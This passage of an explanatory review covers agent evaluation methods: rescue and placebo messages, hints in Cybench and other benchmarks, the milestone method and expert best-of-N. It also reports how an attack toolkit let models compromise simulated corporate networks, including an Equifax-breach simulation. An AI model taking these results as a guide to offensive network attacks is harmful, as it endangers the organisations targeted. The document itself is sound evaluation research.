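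$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{32}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0000026.$$

That is about one in 390,000. The calculation leaves out the other 55 pairs, in which both runs succeeded or both failed, because they don't favour either message. They do affect the size of the effect, which is $(29 - 3)/87$, or 29.9 percentage points.

Five placebo runs broke down, but no rescue runs did. If something about the agent's behaviour under the placebo made breakdowns more likely, excluding those runs could bias the comparison. The original plan didn't cover runs that broke down partway. Before looking at the outcomes, Shao and colleagues decided to exclude them. They disclosed the change and recalculated the result under both extreme assumptions. If all five lost runs would have reached the gate, the $p$-value stays the same, because the rescue runs on those seeds also reached it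 and the new pairs would not be discordant. If none would have, the split becomes 34 to 3 and the evidence gets stronger. The effect is 28 points in the first case and 34 in the second, so the missing runs make little difference to the result.

More runs also finished the task with the rescue message, 82 of 87 (94.3%) compared with 56 of 87 (64.4%) without it. The 94.3% is an assisted result, so it doesn't replace the 70% that Flash achieved in its usable baseline runs. But it shows that the extra runs that got through the gate could generally complete the rest of the task.

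Flash finished 63 of the 65 baseline runs that reached the gate, and 86 of the 88 rescue runs that did. Runs that pass a gate unaided may be an unusually favourable sample, but the rescue group must include many runs that would have stopped early without the message, and they seem to have done just as well afterwards. On this task, the success rate among baseline runs that reached the gate was therefore a good forecast of how runs would do without the early obstacle, although an evaluator couldn't have known this without running the experiment.

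The benefit was 30 percentage points compared with the placebo and 23 compared with no message (86 of 90 against 65 of 90). The comparison with the placebo isolates the effect of the information from that of the interruption. The comparison with no message is closer to what an evaluator would gain in practice by adding the hint, but Shao and colleagues treat comparisons with this baseline as descriptive only.

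The experiment supports the claim that trouble with protocols was one cause of Flash's early failures. Missed gates fell from 30 to 4, so it was probably the main cause on this task. About two thirds of the placebo runs still got through, so it didn't always stop the agent. It's less clear how the message helped. A list of services and their protocols may correct a mistaken belief, or it may only remind the agent that there are web services to look at. A third message that is equally relevant to the task but doesn't mention protocols could help separate these explanations.

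### What a matched pair holds fixed

The 29 pairs aren't necessarily 29 instances on which the agent needed the message, because the seed doesn't fix the model's choices. Shah notes that models that companies host on shared servers can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical sampling seeds to one such model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. Shao and colleagues also called their models through an outside service, so two runs of one seed are best thought of as separate attempts at the same instance.

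Luck seems to explain much of what happened within pairs. If the seeds made no difference, every rescue run would have a 95.4% chance of reaching the gate and every placebo run a 65.5% chance. Among 87 pairs, we would then expect both runs to reach the gate in about 54, only the rescue run in 29, only the placebo run in 3, and neither in 1. Rounded to whole numbers, these expected counts match the observed ones. There is no sign that some seeds were much harder than others, but with only four rescue failures, this is not strong evidence that all the seeds were equally hard.

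On the same assumption, two *placebo* runs of each seed would disagree on about 39 of the 87 seeds, more than the 32 on which rescue and placebo disagreed, but those 39 would split roughly evenly. The case for the rescue message therefore depends on how unevenly the 32 disagreements split, not on how many there were.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which compares agents that fix software bugs with and without a diagnosis, points out a related limitation of McNemar's test. The test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. To address this, the paper repeats some of the comparisons. In the rescue design, running each message several times on each seed would show which instances the message helps with, but would take correspondingly more compute.

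### The same message and a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the study on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They kept the seeds, messages, timing, limits and order of the runs, and fixed the analysis plan before seeing the new model's results. This time they included the rule about technical faults in the plan. Three runs broke down, but only one affected the main comparison, leaving 91 pairs.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
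|---|---|---|
| Reached the gate with rescue | 83/87 (95.4%) | 72/91 (79.1%) |
| Reached the gate with placebo | 57/87 (65.5%) | 90/91 (98.9%) |
| Pairs favouring rescue / placebo | 29 / 3 | 1 / 19 |
| Finished with rescue | 82/87 (94.3%) | 28/91 (30.8%) |
| Finished with placebo | 56/87 (64.4%) | 40/91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after reaching the gate, all three conditions | 205/210 (97.6%) | 90/249 (36.1%) |

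The message that helped the older model made the newer one less likely to reach the gate, by 19.8 percentage points. Only 1 pair favoured the message and 19 went against it, a split that is very unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.00004$), even if the missing placebo run counts as a failure ($p \approx 0.0002$). The reversal also appears when Shao and colleagues look only at the seeds that were usable for both models. An evaluator who pooled the two studies would find 30 pairs in favour of the message and 22 against, and might conclude that it has very little effect.

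Whether the message also lowered the newer model's chance of *finishing* is much less certain. The rate was 30.8% with the rescue message and 44.0% with the placebo, but the 40 discordant pairs split 26 to 14, which gives a $p$-value of 0.081. The exact version of McNemar's test that Shao and colleagues used is known to be cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how the test behaves in 9,595 scenarios and found that, at a nominal error rate of 5%, its actual rate averaged only about 2%. They recommend the mid-$p$ version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed:

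$$p_{\text{mid}} = 0.081 - \binom{40}{14}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.060.$$

This is closer to the threshold but still above it. In any case, switching tests after seeing the data would have undermined the point of fixing the plan.

The message may have affected finishing even though the result was not significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 27 points to no change. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, a study with 40 discordant pairs would reach significance only about 44% of the time. Shao and colleagues had chosen 92 seeds to detect the effect they expected on the older model's exposure, and reused that number without recalculating.

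The published totals suggest that the supposedly inert placebo message may have helped the newer model finish, though it had no such effect on the older one. Across the three conditions, the newer model saw the value and went on to finish in 90 runs. The placebo runs account for 40 of these and the rescue runs for 28 or 29, which leaves 21 or 22 for the runs without a message. (This assumes that the model cannot finish without first seeing the value, as the task is meant to ensure.) About 90 runs without a message were usable, so their success rate was roughly 24%, compared with 44% under the placebo. This comparison was unplanned, and the difference could partly be luck. If it holds up, the rescue message would look harmful compared with the placebo but mildly helpful compared with no message, and an evaluator who had only one of these comparisons would be misled.

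### Why the effect reversed

Shao and colleagues did not establish why the message backfired. The benefit disappeared because the newer model reached the gate in 98.9% of placebo runs, which left the message almost no room to help. That doesn't explain why about a fifth of the rescue runs missed the gate. Placebo runs were interrupted at the same moment, so something in the message's content must have caused the misses. The agent may, for instance, have treated the message as an instruction about where to go next and skipped exploration it would otherwise have done. An evaluator could look for a hypothesis in the transcripts of the 19 pairs in which only the placebo run reached the gate, but would need a separate experiment to test it.

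The newer model's unexplained failures after the gate are now the larger problem. One possible cause is the scaffold, which Shao and colleagues first used with the Gemini 2.5 models and deliberately left unchanged. For example, it limits each response to 1,024 tokens, so a model that writes longer responses might have them cut off. If the scaffold were responsible, the 36.1% would partly reflect a poor fit between it and the model. Keeping everything fixed was still the right choice for testing whether the old diagnosis carried over, since adapting the message to the newer model would have tested something different.

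Other researchers have proposed controls that could narrow down the explanations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a system called REFLECT, which tests repair messages against a placebo and against the same kind of repair at the wrong step. Here, a wrong-step control could show whether the protocol information does harm whenever it arrives or only near the start. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares a recovery attempt, such as giving the agent a fresh view of its environment, with letting the agent continue from the same task state. Because both continuations start from the same state, comparing them can reveal when the recovery rescued the agent and when it did harm. In Shao and colleagues' study, the runs of a seed started separately, so they could already differ in the two commands before the message.

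The rescue experiment seems to have had no independent replication or published reply. The evidence comes from one preprint, and both confirmatory studies used the medium version of a single artificial task with two models from Google's Gemini Flash line. Within those limits, the two main results are solid because each comes from a comparison fixed in advance and holds under the worst assumptions about missing runs. They don't establish how often hints backfire in general, but one clear reversal is enough to show that an evaluator can't assume a hint tested on one model will help its successor. Repeating the rescue and placebo arms on a new model would take 184 runs at this sample size, or fewer if a smaller study could rule out an effect large enough to matter.

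## How much do hints and other help change scores?

Shao and colleagues' message told agents a single fact at the same early point in every run. Other evaluators have given agents guiding questions, pages of advice, step-by-step instructions and custom software, whether at the start, throughout the run, or only when the agent is stuck. The effects range from almost nothing to a ninefold improvement, and in a few cases scores fell.

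### Guiding questions in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each, the agent must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. *Cybench* also divides each task into subtasks, which are questions with known answers, the last of which always asks for the flag. In guided runs, the agent receives the questions one at a time. It has a limited number of actions and one answer for each question, and it keeps its memory between questions.

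The benchmark has three scores. The unguided score is an end-to-end result, the share of tasks in which the agent obtains the flag without seeing the questions. The subtask-guided score is an assisted result, the share of tasks in which the agent obtains the flag after working through the earlier questions. The subtask score is the share of a task's questions that the agent answers correctly in guided runs, averaged over the tasks.

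A later question can reveal the answer to an earlier one that the agent got wrong. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a weakness, and the next question named the file. GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions correctly and obtained the flag. A subtask score of 80% on that task therefore doesn't mean the model could have got 80% of the way alone.

The original results for eight models, converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, were as follows.

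| Model | Flags without questions (of 40) | Flags with questions (of 40) | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

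With the questions, four models obtained more flags, three obtained fewer, and one obtained the same number. The total rose from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320. Llama 3.1 405B changed the most, going from three solved tasks to six. Even if those six included the original three, McNemar's test would give a $p$-value of 0.25, so none of these changes is clearly more than luck.

Zhang and colleagues report that no model without the questions solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but the questions helped GPT-4o solve one that had taken 52 minutes. However, o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions and gained no flags. The questions may also hinder an agent, because it has to follow the route they lay out and can't save its actions for the stage where it needs them most.

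Changes to the scaffold had similarly mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues gave the two best models a more flexible terminal and, separately, web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold, and GPT-4o did worse.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it attempted, in all ten trials of each. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and no longer informative enough about the best models.

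### A page of advice in Memphis

The largest measured gain comes from a task unrelated to hacking. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo by chat. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five short shifts to get as many USB desk lamps built as possible, and it ended up with two lamps.

They then built a simulation of the first two shifts. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, using the stock and prices that the real workers found. The seed supplies plausible values for anything the real workers didn't see, so each seed produces a slightly different version of the city. The score is the number of acceptable lamps delivered by the deadline.

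In half the runs, the agent also gets a one-page note of the kind a previous manager might leave. The note names the streets where electronics shops sell the parts, describes a combination of parts that works, and says that shop staff can point a worker to a nearby electrician. It also gives practical advice, such as starting the wiring on the first day, and lists earlier managers' mistakes. It warns that the phone stands that hold the lights up are scarce, but doesn't say which shops have them.

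Ahmed and Khalil ran GPT-6.1 Sol once with the note and once without it on each of five seeds. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times per seed in each condition, so its figures here are averages.

| Lamps delivered | Seed 10 | Seed 11 | Seed 12 | Seed 13 | Seed 14 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no note | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with note | 10 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9.2 |
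| Claude Opus 5.5, no note | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with note | 0.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 0.0 to 2.6 lamps without the note and 7.4 to 11.2 with it. Ahmed and Khalil bootstrapped these intervals by repeatedly drawing five seeds from the original five, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the mean varied. With only five seeds, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A standard $t$-interval for the average gain of 8.2 lamps runs from about 5.2 to 11.2, which is wider than their interval of 6.6 to 10.2 but still well above zero. The note also helped on every seed in two earlier rounds, which used previous versions of the simulation.

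The runs with the note also show that the task is possible. Without them, a mean of 1.0 could have meant that the simulated city didn't contain enough parts.

The 8.2 extra lamps are harder to interpret. Some of the note is local knowledge that no newcomer could have. But on two seeds, GPT-6.1 Sol failed without the note because it rejected ready-made stands as too expensive and strapped or wrapped the lights around water bottles instead. The note warns against this mistake and advises comparing the price of a stand with the whole budget. So it corrects a bad judgement as well as filling gaps in knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A second note with only the addresses and the parts would have been a useful comparison.

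The simulation also makes the recommended plan a bit too easy, because its electricians always finish the wiring on time. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would lower the score of each run with the note by about 0.04 lamps if short, or by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps if they lasted about two hours on the day of collection. These estimates ignore any lamps after the ninth, so the true loss could be larger, but most of the gain would probably remain.

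Claude Opus 5.5 gained only 2.4 lamps from the note, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.4. Its gains in the three rounds were 0.0, 4.6 and 2.6, so an evaluator who stopped after the first would have concluded that the note didn't help. On one seed in that round, Opus delivered eight lamps without the note. With the note, it delivered none that counted, because it had built 13 lamps around a light of unknown voltage.

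This doesn't show that Opus is worse at following advice. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the note twice using runs by GPT-6.1 Sol, and the last revision added warnings about that model's mistakes. Opus was usually short of stands, and the note has no advice on where to find more. The two models also used different scaffolds, and GPT-6.1 Sol both ran the simulated city and graded the lamps.

### A reminder and a worked example

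A hint can also contain almost no new information. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-sentence reminder in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A typical goal is to put a heated mug on a side table, and a typical mistake is to put it there without heating it.

Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations from 66 tasks in which the agent was at the destination with an object it still had to heat, cool or clean. Six systems continued from these situations, each choosing its actions from a list. Three were decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option, and the others were general language models used in the same way. Because the researchers fixed the situations in advance, the hint could not change where the systems started.

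A hint to consider possible dependencies among the task's requirements changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points, depending on the system. Liu and colleagues then added a worked example explaining that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table. Success rates rose from 41.7% to 58.3% for one version of the language model Qwen and from 46.6% to 58.6% for another. They also rose from 20.8% to 32.1% for GPT Decisions and from 19.0% to 24.1% for JEV, another decision model, but barely changed for GPT Luna.

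The strongest system, Decider v1.2, fell from 89.7% to 85.3%, a difference of only five states out of 116. Even if no states changed in the other direction, the $p$-value would be 0.06, so the example may not have done any harm.

The reminder may have done so little because the systems could already identify the right step. JEV's difficulty was that it favoured an easier action that also appeared in the goal. When Liu and colleagues shortened the goal from putting a heated mug on the table to just heating a mug, the probability that JEV gave to actions towards the necessary step rose from 14.6% to 77.6%. Shortening the goal removed the easier action, but it also changed the task.

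Anthropic saw something similar in a test that gave models 50 groups of known browser crashes to turn into working attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the evaluators removed the crashes caused by the two most exploitable bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised these two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly.

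### Hints that wait for a stall

Some evaluators give help only when the agent stops making progress. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 short adventure games, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played by controlling a mouse and keyboard. The researchers took hints from complete walkthroughs and grouped them by game milestone. In a murder mystery, the agent received a hint only after 100 steps without reaching a new milestone. It reached every milestone in 758 turns with these hints, but only one in 1,000 turns without them.

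Hints didn't help in a game about escaping from an office. The agent received them every 50 turns and still failed to reach the first milestone. The difference is probably due to what the hints left for the agent to do. In the murder mystery, they specified where to go, whom to talk to and which object to use. In the office game, they identified the pattern to look at but didn't describe it, so the agent still had to recognise it on the screen. With only two games, and apparently one run of each kind, there are too few results to measure how much hints help.

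Giving hints only after a stall limits help to where the agent seems to need it, but it also means that different runs are different tests. One run may finish the game without any hints and another may receive the solution to every stage, and both would count as complete. The total of 758 turns doesn't show how many hints the agent needed.

Suppose two models play a six-stage game, and a hint always gets them through a stage where they would otherwise stay stuck. Model A passes each stage unaided 90% of the time, and model B 30% of the time. With hints, both models finish 100% of runs. Without hints, A would finish about 53% of runs and B fewer than 0.1%. When hints are available, the difference between the models still shows in the average number of hints they use per run, which is 0.6 for A and 4.2 for B.

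The fair way to test hints is to compare runs with the hint rule switched on to runs with it switched off, whether or not a hint ever appears. This measures the effect of the whole rule, including the steps the agent wastes before each hint. Six stalls of 100 steps each, for example, would use 600 steps of a 1,000-step budget. Comparing runs that received many hints with runs that received few wouldn't show whether hints work, because the runs with many hints are the ones that got stuck most often.

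The threshold for giving a hint can favour one model over another. An agent that explores carefully for 100 steps gets a hint even if it was about to succeed, while a faster agent never sees that hint. Sending a message at a fixed early point, as Shao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Does success with a toolkit forecast success without one?

Software can help an agent more directly than advice can, by doing part of the work. In June 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University described a toolkit that turns a model's high-level decisions about an attack into the technical commands that carry them out. They tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With the toolkit, models took over five of the networks completely and four more partially. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single stolen file. The researchers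 had designed some of the tools with these networks in mind.

An evaluator might use a result like this to predict what later models could do. If a model can already plan the attack, a later one may manage the technical work too. Anthropic published a comparison in January 2026 that allows a rough check of this prediction, using a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Without the toolkit, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the target machines and gave up, but with it, the model completed the attack. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in 2 of 5 trials.

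On this network, the assisted result did predict what a later model could do alone, although 2 out of 5 is consistent with a true success rate from 5% to 85%. Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit took data from all 48 databases, while Anthropic credits the unaided Sonnet 4.5 with taking data from at least two.

On other networks, predictions based on the 2025 result would have overestimated Sonnet 4.5's unaided performance. That result suggested at least partial success on nine networks out of ten, but Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of nine. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary that the model succeeded unaided on "a minority of the networks".

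The assisted runs tested only the work that the toolkit left to the model. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to recover when its first approach failed. Runs in which the toolkit does the technical work provide little evidence about how soon a later model will succeed alone, because that depends on how quickly models acquire those missing abilities.

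Cybench shows an error in the opposite direction. In 2024, no model obtained more than 17.5% of the flags even with the guiding questions. Less than two years later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task it attempted. An assisted result can therefore look like a good or bad forecast, depending heavily on which later model it is compared with. A better test would use many tasks and check whether the ones earlier models could complete only with help are the first that later models complete alone. If so, assisted results would predict the order in which abilities arrive, even if not the dates.

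### Why the effects differ so much

The forms of help differ in what they give away and when, and so do their effects.

| Help | What it gives away | When it arrives | Change in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench questions | A route, and sometimes earlier answers | One stage at a time | −1 to +3 tasks out of 40 |
| Memphis note | Where to find parts, a plan, common mistakes | At the start | +8.2 lamps for GPT-6.1 Sol, +2.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
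| ALFWorld reminder | Almost nothing | At every step from a fixed state | −2.8 to +5.2 points |
| ALFWorld reminder with example | The correct order of steps | At every step from a fixed state | −4.4 to +16.6 points |
| Adventure game hints | The next actions | After a stall, or every 50 turns | From one milestone to all in one game, none in the other |
| Attack toolkit | Execution of the technical steps | Throughout the run | From almost no success to at least partial success on 9 of 10 networks |

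These effects are measured in units too different to average, but how much information a hint gives is a poor guide to how much it helps. The walkthrough hints in the office game gave away far more than Shao and colleagues' list of protocols but didn't help, while the list helped Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably. Help seems to make a large difference when it removes whatever is stopping the agent and the agent can do the rest of the task.

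Most of the negative effects are small enough to be luck. The clearest harm from a hint is still the same list's effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Decider v1.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best unaided systems in their experiments, also did slightly worse with help. This is weak evidence that hints hurt stronger models, because a system that already succeeds almost every time has little to gain, so any disturbance will mostly show up as a loss. Two of the weaker models on Cybench, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also lost a task each.

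A large gain can also reflect how much work the evaluator put into fitting the hint to the model, as GPT-6.1 Sol's gain in Memphis probably does. It still shows that some hint is enough to get the agent through. A small gain is harder to interpret, because a different hint might have worked much better. Claude Opus 5.5 might have gained far more from a note that addressed its own mistakes, but Ahmed and Khalil did not test one.

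## Can success rates for separate stages be combined into one for the whole task?

An intermediate start lets an evaluator measure an agent's success rate on one part of a task. In the milestone method, the evaluator measures every part this way and multiplies the rates to estimate how often the agent would finish the whole task. The method is appealing because it can estimate success rates too low to observe directly. If an agent finishes a task once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs it 100 times will almost certainly see only failures.

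Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities in which no full run succeeded. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked it against full runs in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models, but the errors they found come mainly from the method.

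### Why testing stages separately saves runs

As with the steps of a task, the estimate is the product of the success rates, $p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$, where $p_i$ is the success rate of stage $i$. The method assumes that an agent can finish only by passing every stage in a fixed order. Each later stage needs its own intermediate start. This can be a golden solution, a correct solution written by a human, but using one can bias the estimate in either direction. Højmark and colleagues instead reused the model's own work. They ran the first stage 100 times and saved each successful transcript, along with how many of its 30 allowed messages remained. For each of 100 trials of the next stage, they picked one of these transcripts at random and let the agent continue from it. Saving the message count matters because an agent that used 20 messages on the first stage should have only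 10 left for the rest.

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one 1 time in 20, so it finishes 1 time in 400. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of no completions at all, and a single completion would make the success rate look four times too high. About 95 of the runs never reach the second stage. The milestone method gives each stage 100 trials. With $N$ independent trials per stage, the variance of the estimate is

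$$\prod_i \left(p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}\right) - \prod_i p_i^2,$$

which is about 0.0000026 here, compared with 0.0000249 for 100 full runs. The milestone estimate therefore has about 9.6 times less variance. (The researchers got 9.5 from a simulation.) It is still rough, because its standard error is 65% of the true rate, down from 200%.

Adding more stages reduces the standard error further, but by less each time. If the same 1-in-400 task had four equally hard stages, each with 100 trials, the standard error would be 38% of the true rate. With eight stages it would be 30%, and with sixteen 27%. Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task never increases the variance, as long as the fixed-order assumption holds and each stage gets as many trials as the whole task would have had. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula above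 gives the same result.

The practical gain is smaller than 9.6. If a run ends as soon as the agent fails a stage, 100 full runs involve about 105 stage attempts, while the milestone method uses 200. Those 200 attempts would be enough for about 190 full runs, which reduces the advantage to a factor of about five.

Reusing saved transcripts also adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. If the first-stage success rate is 1 in 20, a hundred trials produce about five successes, and a hundred second-stage trials would reuse each one about 20 times. Suppose half of all first-stage successes are sloppy and never lead to success in the second stage, while the other half lead to it 10% of the time. The second-stage success rate still averages 5%, but the estimate now depends on how many of the five are sloppy, which roughly doubles its variance. About 3% of the time, all five are sloppy, and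 the estimate for the whole task is zero no matter how many second-stage trials the evaluator runs.

### What happened on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight stages, such as following a trail of puzzles through folders or calculating a quantity of freon. They chose tasks where each stage depends on the previous one, which should suit the method. For each task, they compared the milestone estimate with the success rate in 100 full runs. They calculated that rate under idealized grading, which required the agent to submit the correct value for every stage in the right order, and under outcome-based grading, which counted only the final answer.

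| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate | Full runs correct at every stage, in order | Full runs with correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |

With idealized grading, the success rate in the full runs fell within the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. With outcome-based grading, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the milestone estimate was too low each time. On two of those seven, it was outside by only one or two percentage points, which could easily be sampling error, since a rate observed over 100 full runs can be several points off. The gaps on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be sampling error.

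Across all ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 full runs (58%) ended with the correct answer, but only 461 (46%) also had every stage correct and in order. The milestone estimates average 44%, so the method measured success by the prescribed route fairly accurately. The estimates fall short of the overall success rate mostly because they leave out runs that reached the correct answer by another route.

The one miss under idealized grading, on the agent script task, may be due to chance. The estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, and the 1% it was compared with came from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time. But the researchers noticed that only seven first-stage trials had passed and that all seven solutions looked poor, which is the problem with saved transcripts described above.

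### How successful runs get left out

An agent's success rate on a task is the sum of its success rates by every possible route:

$$P(\text{finish}) = P(\text{finish by the listed stages}) + P(\text{finish some other way}).$$

The milestone method estimates only the first of these terms, but 33 of the 79 successful runs on the scavenger hunt counted toward the other.

Runs can depart from the list of stages in several ways. An agent may do the stages in a different order, as people do with crossword clues. It may skip a stage or guess its way past one. One of the ten tasks had a stage with 12 possible answers, so an agent that couldn't solve it still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. An agent may also use a method the evaluator didn't expect. On a task about how long a marathon runner would take to reach the Moon, the expected intermediate result was a speed in kilometres per hour,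 but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes a run only appears to depart from the list, because the agent passes a stage but forgets to submit the result or submits it in the wrong format, and the grader doesn't record the pass.

Agents that can correct their own mistakes cause a similar problem. The product formula assumes that an agent that fails a stage fails the whole task, but in a full run an agent may submit a wrong intermediate value, notice an inconsistency, and fix it. As agents get better at recovering, a method that stops them at their first mistake will underestimate their success rates by more.

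The method works best when the steps must be done in a set order. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks asked the agent to download Bitcoin software, create a wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to imagine doing these in another order. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a task that suits the method even better, because the strategy is fixed and the correct input and output of every step are known in advance. The researchers can therefore test the model on a random selection of steps, as if every earlier step had gone well, and use the result to predict the cost and reliability of the full system.

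Even then, a small error in the measured rate has a large effect over a long task. If a model made no mistakes in 10,000 test steps, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean around 300 mistakes over a million steps. The system in that paper reduces errors by having several model outputs vote on each step, so its success rate for the whole task isn't simply the measured success rate multiplied across the steps.

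For ordinary tasks, an evaluator can keep only the checkpoints that every successful run must pass. Dropping the others loses little precision, because the first few divisions provide most of the reduction in variance. On Cooling Tower, for instance, a successful run probably has to exchange messages with the control equipment but probably does not have to break into a particular office computer.

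### Which rates belong in the product

Even when the stages must happen in a fixed order, multiplying their separate success rates can give the wrong rate for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the separate rates gives 25%, but the agent completes both steps 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the agent never completes both.

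The product is exact if each rate covers only cases where all the earlier steps succeeded. In the version where both steps need heads, the second step succeeds every time the first one does, and 50% × 100% gives the correct 50%. Measuring a later stage from a prepared start on every instance of a task doesn't give this conditional rate, because it includes instances on which the agent would rarely have reached that stage.

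In the earlier example with easy and hard instances, the early stage has a success rate of 50%, and the late stage, measured on every instance, has a success rate of 55%. Their product is 27.5%, but 41.5% of full runs finish. Multiplying the two rates for each instance and then averaging the products gives the correct 41.5%.

Real agents seem to show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues recorded step-by-step success in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and found that steps tended to succeed or fail together within a game. For both models they tested, multiplying the separate step rates underestimated the success rate for any sequence longer than a few steps.

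An average over subtasks can't replace the separate rates either. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks in one setting. If every task had ten subtasks, an agent with that subtask rate could complete anywhere from none of the tasks to 89.7% of them, depending on whether its failures were spread over all the tasks or concentrated in a few.

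Combining the best results from separate runs causes an error in the other direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, point out that one run must solve every part of a task, whereas an evaluator looking over a batch may see each part solved in a different run. Suppose an agent solves each of two independent parts 20% of the time. In ten runs, there is an 80% chance that both parts get solved at least once, but only a 34% chance that at least one run solves both. Seeing an agent pass every stage at some point is therefore not evidence that it can usually do the whole task within ten tries.

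The same experiments suggest that a stage's success rate depends partly on how the evaluator presents the earlier work. Four DeepSeek models solved the second of two unrelated maths problems 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% of the time when it included an answer to it. The difference is large enough to change an estimate for the whole task substantially, though it may be due to the two prompts' different instructions.

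### Expert best-of-N

The milestone method gives little information about a stage that the agent never passes. If the agent fails the first stage in all ten attempts, the product of the stage success rates is zero, although the true rate for that stage could be as high as 26%. For such stages, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, in which a human steers the agent and the evaluator tries to measure how much steering it needed.

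At each step, the model generates $N$ possible continuations, which the evaluator sorts from the most to the least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. Picking number $i$ costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of information. The first continuation costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6. Each bit halves the estimate, so a run in which the expert picks numbers $i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_k$ gives

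$$P(\text{finish}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

These fractions come from an assumed distribution over the list. They add up to 1 if the list is infinite, and they get smaller further down the list, where a choice presumably requires more help.

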